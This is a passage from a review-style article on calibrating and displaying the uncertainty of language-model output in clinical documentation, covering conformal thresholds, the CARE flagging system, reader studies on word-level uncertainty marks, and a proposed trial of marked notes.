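A new hospital or note template can break the guarantee by changing the scores. Suppose the new template puts doses in a table that the model reads poorly, and 30% of the correct doses now score above 0.85. The list then includes the correct dose only 70% of the time, and nothing in the output reveals the change. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn in *SConU* that there is no limit to how far the error rate can rise when cases violate exchangeability.

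Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a different mix of patients by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This requires the relation between the input and the correct answer to stay the same, so it cannot correct for a template that changes this relation, for example by filling in normal examination findings that nobody checked.

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a 2026 scoping review by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, describes weighting and other variants. It covers 106 studies of language models in all fields, only some of which use medical data. In its comparison of published methods, those that used other signals, such as agreement among sampled answers, came closer to the target error rate and gave smaller sets than those based on token probabilities. The reviewers had expected the token-probability methods to give more informative results. The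 difference was larger for open-ended text. *TECP* (2025) calculates token entropy from sampled answers and sets a threshold by the steps above. Its tests on six models used general questions, and its guarantee applies to sets of whole answers, not to single words in a note.

### Limiting errors in extracted data

When a model extracts data from health records, a hospital may care most about the share of accepted entries that are wrong. Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, set a limit on that share. One language model extracts the entries, another judges them, and a calibrated threshold determines which ones the system accepts. They tested the method on 10,000 visits to 898 practices with three record systems. The variety of practices is a strength, but the limit applies to the average error rate, so a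 practice with unusual notes could have a much higher rate.

A later experiment shows that the threshold depends on the text. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, 2.3% of the entries that GPT-4.1 extracted from drug labels were wrong, so the system could accept every entry and stay within a 5% error limit overall. When each section of the label had to meet the limit separately, the system rejected 59.8% of the entries on drug interactions and all of those on use in children. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most label sections but overconfident on chest X-ray reports, so a threshold set on one kind of document would not suit the other.

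On the X-ray reports, with the error limit set to 10%, the system rejected 19.6% of the entries from Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% of those from GPT-4.1. About 13% of the accepted test entries from Llama and 12% of those from GPT-4.1 were still wrong. The paper describes the 10% limit as guaranteed, but its formula only requires the observed error rate in the calibration data to be at most 10%, which leaves no margin for chance. The framework it builds on requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to stay below the limit.

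The experiment also split individual entries at random between calibration and testing, so entries from the same report could be in both groups. The error rate for new patients could therefore be higher than the measured rate.

### Flagging unsupported and omitted sentences

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to whole summaries. It also searches the source for omitted facts, which scoring the summary's own words cannot detect. In the main tests, Llama-3.3-70B writes the summaries. GPT-5-mini judges each sentence five times, and its average verdict is the sentence's score. GPT-5 provides the labels for calibration.

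For unsupported statements, the system flags every summary sentence with a support score at or below $\lambda$. A summary counts as a failure if it contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. The system chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\text{failures among the } n \text{ calibration summaries} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 350 calibration summaries and $\alpha = 0.15$, this allows at most 51 failures. The extra 1 in the numerator is a precaution that counts the new summary as a failure.

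Flagging omissions requires two thresholds, because the system shows the reviewer only source sentences that are both important and probably missing from the summary. Setting the importance threshold first and then adding an uncalibrated threshold for missing content does not work. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, reviewers would not have seen 19% to 50% of the omissions, depending on the dataset.

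CARE instead tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences. It stops at the first pair for which the data cannot rule out an average miss rate above 15%. Among the pairs that passed, it picks the one that shows the fewest sentences. The average miss rate for that pair is then at most 15%, with 95% confidence. This requires at least 19 labelled documents, even if none has a missed omission, because $0.85^{18}$ is above 0.05. Lowering the limit to 5% would require at least 59.

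| Source documents | Summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| MIMIC hospital records | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Multi-note discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
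| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

All the miss rates are below 15%, but the check for omissions saves little reading on long records. The multi-note discharge records average 359 sentences, and the system shows the reviewer 236 of them. It still fails to show at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents, because the guarantee limits only the average share of omissions missed.

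Flagging unsupported sentences is more practical than withholding whole summaries. Withholding enough summaries to meet the same 15% limit would mean rejecting 28% to 84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentence.

A token-level score could replace the judge's support score, for example by giving each sentence the highest score of any of its tokens. Calibration would control the miss rate, but a weak score would require flagging many more sentences. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the system could meet the miss-rate limit only by flagging every sentence. Common fixed thresholds could instead flag too few sentences. At 0.5, the failure rate for unsupported sentences exceeded 15% in five of seven tests.

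The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. On 46 documents labelled by two clinicians, the system flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences they marked between them (88%). For omissions from consultation notes, the average miss rate was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the limit. The samples are small, at 15 or 16 documents of each type. Teams can avoid depending on GPT-5 by calibrating on clinicians' labels, but would still have to decide whose standard to use.

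Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper also tried an earlier version of the system. They completed 75 reviews, 37 with its flags and 38 without. Each review involved highlighting important facts that the summary had left out and then editing the summary.

| Result | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE showed | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
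| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission the system displayed, even if the clinician ignored it. The increase in omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only 17.7% of the system's omission flags and 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights were correct. In 70 edited summaries relabelled by GPT-5, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The study therefore shows that the system can display more omissions to a reviewer without adding time, but not that it improves the final summaries.

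### Running and monitoring the system

The choice of score determines where the computation can run. Probes need an open model's hidden states, which a hospital can compute on its own machines. CARE's default judge is a commercial model, so the hospital has to send it the patient's record. Local scorers avoid this, but in nearly every case the ones Bedi and colleagues tested needed more flags to meet the same limit on unsupported sentences.

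Delay and cost also vary. A probe adds almost no time if the model that writes the text also scores it, while checking a finished note takes a separate pass. CARE costs from $0.003 for a chest X-ray report to $0.87 for a long discharge record, mostly because the judge rates the importance of every source sentence. Each round of rewriting adds a detector run and a new draft.

Thresholds also need to be rechecked when the records or the model that writes the summaries change. Bedi and colleagues applied omission thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibrating. The miss rate stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other, probably because the original thresholds had left a wide safety margin. Thresholds for unsupported sentences have less margin. When the researchers calibrated on the shorter multi-note discharge records and tested on the longer ones, the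 failure rate rose to 17.5%. Changing the summarizing model can also greatly increase the workload. After recalibration, the share of flagged sentences in consultation summaries was 13.7% with Llama-3.3-70B and 62.0% with GPT-5.

A hospital should recalibrate its flagging thresholds after changing the summarising model, the scoring model, the prompt or the note template. Between changes, it can track the number of flags per note, the distribution of scores and the length of the records. A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to investigate, but the miss rate can change even when they are stable. To measure it, clinicians have to check a random sample of complete notes, including notes without flags.

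The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of notes normally contain a missed error, clinicians check 50 notes a month, and the hospital investigates if they find at least ten with a missed error. A false alarm would occur in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 30%, the hospital would notice within a month 96% of the time, but only 56% of the time if it rose to 20%. Smaller changes would take several months to detect, so the hospital should also add up the results across months.

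## Showing uncertainty to clinicians and patients

Flagging an uncertain word prevents an error only if the reader notices the flag, checks the right part of the record and makes the right correction. How the flag is displayed affects all three steps. Most experiments on marking uncertain words have used quiz questions, computer code or translations. The marks sometimes helped people find mistakes, but they could also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

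### Turning scores into marks

If a program shaded every word by its score, most of the shading would fall on words that nobody needs to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, coloured a token red if its log probability was below −1 (a probability of about 0.37) and pink if it was below −0.5 (0.61), then removed the colour from articles such as "the". For a clinical note, a team could limit marks to drugs, doses, dates, diagnoses, negations and sides of the body. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A clinician will notice that error without a mark, so marks are most useful on plausible errors such as a wrong dose.

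Readers also need whole words marked rather than individual tokens. Bo and colleagues coloured the full word if any of its tokens qualified, while *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* averages the tokens' log probabilities. The first rule is safer for drug names because averaging can mask one unlikely token. The three tokens of the earlier drug name have probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99. The first token's log probability is −1.61, so the first rule would colour the whole name red. The average is −0.54, which barely qualifies for pink.

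People tend to prefer colours to numbers. Programmers interviewed for *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), the favourite design coloured every phrase by its factuality score. The researchers wrote those scores by hand, so the result is evidence of what people like but not of whether the colours help them find errors. Colouring every phrase also visibly marks high-scoring text as reliable, which could discourage readers from checking it. Readers will take any displayed number as the chance of an error, so it has to be calibrated.

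Users in several experiments wanted to adjust the threshold themselves. But a clinician who hides most of the marks also raises the miss rate, and any limit the hospital set during calibration no longer holds. A hospital could fix the threshold for doses and allergies and let clinicians adjust it for general advice.

A mark should also link to the relevant part of the record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. A link to the record is therefore a safer default than a model-written justification of the wording. If no passage in the record supports a drug, the link could open the medication list, where the drug ought to appear.

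The way scores are displayed can matter even when the scores are the same. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long AI-written texts on general topics and allowed them five checks per text. One display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other used the same scoring model but ranked specific phrases, explained each concern and suggested how to check it. With the second display, the average number of checks used on correct statements fell from 1.75 to 0.13, and the average time fell from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. Participants judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with the second display and 62.5% with sentence labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

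### Four displays and 192 readers

The most direct test of word-level marks on medical text is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang recruited 192 people in the United States, none with a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

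The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed no uncertainty, and another showed a single score for the whole answer. A third split the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score, and drew them as a diagram. The fourth worked at the word level, shading less probable words in darker red and showing exact values when participants hovered over them. Participants could set a threshold so that it shaded only words with higher uncertainty.

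| Display | Agreed with AI | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

Word-level marks were the only display that significantly changed overall agreement with the AI, increasing it. They did not improve accuracy, because people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones in nearly equal measure. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same changes would have raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, but people would still have accepted a larger share of its errors, which in a clinical note would enter the record. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the increase in agreement did not differ significantly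 between right and wrong answers, and another table in the paper lists agreement with wrong answers as 47.2% without marks and 58.3% with them.

Word-level marks also did not significantly change how often people opened links or searched the web, and people who saw the marks did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. The reasoning diagram reduced link opening from 55.7% of questions with no uncertainty display to 31.8%, and web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. People may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. The diagram also lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, while word-level marks had no significant effect on confidence.

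Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people about individual parts of an answer, which makes them more likely to accept the whole answer. A few red words could make the rest of the text look approved. Some participants called the marks an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise".

The marks may also have failed because the shading came from raw token probabilities. A reader could see red on a harmless choice of phrase and none on a false claim that the model had given high probability. No group in the experiment saw accurate word-level marks, so the results cannot show whether the marks failed because of where they appeared or because of how people respond to marks in general.

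The study also cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail. The word-level scores were token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence estimates that the model generated as text when prompted. Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably argue that each level needs its own method in practice, but the differences in results could come from the scores or the graphics. The rise in agreement was one of about a dozen outcomes compared, so it needs replication.

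The participants resemble patients more than clinicians. A patient reading a discharge summary usually has no chart to check it against, and a dose shaded as uncertain could lead them to skip a correct medicine. It would be safer for a clinician to resolve every shaded passage before the patient receives the summary than to leave the shading in.

### Earlier tests on code, search and translation

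An earlier programming study had found the same problem with raw probabilities. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. One version of the code highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694. Another highlighted tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code. The two versions highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

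| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

Probability highlights brought no benefit on any measure. Edit-based highlights made programmers faster than probability highlights did, though the difference in tests passed was not significant. In one task, the code only needed a "0" deleted to pass the tests. The edit-based highlights marked just that character, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return". The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, so they show what good highlights could achieve, not what a detector would achieve on new code. Still, the result is a reason to prefer scores trained on marked errors over raw probabilities for clinical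 notes.

Other experiments had more success with highlights based on probability or confidence. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), shoppers spotted wrong product information substantially more often when confidence was colour-coded. Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. On the logic questions, highlighting made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, and the overall balance did not improve significantly. A plain reminder to verify the answer did improve the balance on those questions.

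Professional translators are a closer comparison with clinicians, because they correct drafts for a living. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them edited machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. They worked either without highlights or with highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a trained error detector, or passages that other professionals had changed. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without.

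However, two-thirds of the translators who used highlights on biomedical text worked more slowly with them than without, and some took twice as long, possibly because they stopped to check terminology. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest they had. Even highlights based on other professionals' edits were not popular. A hospital trial therefore has to count errors rather than ask clinicians whether the highlights helped.

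### Unmarked text, alarm fatigue and responsibility

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested clinicians on notes with individual words marked. The closest is the small CARE study by Bedi and colleagues, which flagged whole sentences. Clinicians in that study removed or rewrote only 56% of the hallucinated sentences.

Marking parts of a note as suspect makes the rest look safe. Several people who used U-Lens said they read the unmarked parts less carefully, and one said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence without a mark. Others spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. Marks could also draw attention away from omissions, which *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes as the main problem with AI note summaries and harder to detect than hallucinations.

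Too many marks cause the opposite problem, alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings after too many prove unfounded. At the rates calculated earlier for model-written summaries, a clinician who signed 20 a day would see about 250 marks, about 220 of them needless. Marking every fact that lacks support in the record could be worse. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from doctors' own discharge summaries and found support in the earlier records for only 18.8%. Many of the others may have been decisions made at discharge or things the patient had said. In summaries by two language models, 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts were supported, so more than a third would still be marked.

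Even accurate marks may not save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts of the patient's data beside the text. They changed an average of 8.3% of the content and found no critical safety problems. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no change from writing the report themselves. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", because a physician who is responsible for every line has to check every line, however good the draft is. The sample is very small, and the ratings are impressions rather than measured times. But junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* also expected to review everything before using an AI-written note.

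Clinicians may not check AI-written notes carefully in a busy clinic. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* points out that they are responsible for the final note but often lack the time and training to check facts, and tend to trust automated output. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians submitted 21.1% of 494 AI-written notes without edits. Some of those notes were presumably correct, so the figure does not measure how carefully clinicians read them.

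One way to limit over-reliance is to show the clinician the unmarked draft first and add the marks after they have read it. The marks then serve as a second check, though this takes longer than going straight to the marked words.

### Model doubt and clinical doubt

Clinicians often change how certain an AI-drafted note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 note sections drafted by two commercial AI scribes at University of California clinics with their final versions. The study searched for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe". Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 in the text they reworded. They added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135.

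Among the 6,568 sections where hedging edits could be scored for direction, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 did not shift overall. The most frequent substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly". Both scribes' drafts showed the same tendency. Dermatologists shifted most towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists and urologists shifted towards certainty on average.

Much of the increase may reflect longer text. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 to 5.45 words per section, so the rate of hedging rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words. The list also contains far more terms for uncertainty than for certainty (386 against 46), and it includes common words such as "or" and "if". The comparison shows that clinicians adjust certainty in both directions, but it is weaker evidence that AI drafts are generally too confident.

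These edits express medical judgement, whereas a mark expresses a program's estimate that the record does not support a word. The two can vary independently:

| Record | Draft | Should the program mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia" | "Possible pneumonia" | No, the doubt is accurate |
| "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" | Yes, the draft is too certain |
| "Confirmed pneumonia" | "Possible pneumonia" | Yes, the draft is not certain enough |
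| No mention of pneumonia | "Pneumonia" | Yes, the diagnosis has no support |

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) applies a similar rule when it checks a draft's claims against a clinician's summary. Its instructions treat certainty as part of the claim, so a draft contradicts the summary if it states a possibility as fact or hedges something the summary states outright.

Confusing the model's uncertainty with a clinician's doubt about the diagnosis could introduce new errors. If a display labels "pneumonia" as "uncertain", a clinician may add "possible" even though an X-ray has confirmed the diagnosis. The next doctor would then mistake a software score for a colleague's judgement and might repeat the X-ray. Raw token probabilities could also flag a correct "possible" just because "likely" and "probable" were plausible wordings, and the clinician might delete the word. A label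 such as "not found in the record" is clearer than "uncertain". The software should remove the marks when the clinician signs the note and keep a separate copy of them for audits.

### A trial of marked notes

The evidence does not show whether marks would keep errors out of patients' records. *From authoring to editing* notes that published work on AI scribes measures documentation time and clinicians' workload, not whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors.

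A first stage could use simulated notes, because planting errors in real ones would be unethical. Researchers would insert wrong doses, reversed negations, unsupported diagnoses and omissions, and randomly assign clinicians to one of three versions: no marks, marks from the detector, or the same number of marks on randomly chosen words of similar types. The version with random marks would show whether the detector's choice of words helps or whether marks on any words make people read more slowly. Some planted errors should have no mark in any version. If clinicians with detector marks missed more of these errors than clinicians without marks, the difference would measure over-reliance.

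The second stage would take place in ordinary care, with naturally occurring errors. Researchers should randomise clinicians rather than notes, since a habit of skipping unmarked text could carry over from one note to the next. Every clinician would first work without marks for a few weeks to establish a baseline. The trial should then run for several months, because alarm fatigue takes time to develop.

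The main outcome would be the share of signed notes that still contain an error that could change treatment. Two reviewers who do not know which version the clinician saw would check a random sample against the full chart and, for scribe notes, the recording. They could use the instrument from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians classified errors as accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations or bias and rated the potential harm from 0 to 5. They should also count how often clinicians deleted correct statements or wrongly added or removed hedges. Computer logs can provide the review time and the number of links opened.

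Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If 10% of signed notes contain a serious error when no marks are shown, detecting a fall to 7% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 1,350 reviewed notes per group, assuming the notes are independent. But notes by the same clinician resemble each other. With 50 notes per clinician and a modest correlation of 0.02, the number almost doubles, to about 2,700 notes from 54 clinicians in each group. The hospital should keep the marks only if errors fall across the whole note, including the unmarked text.
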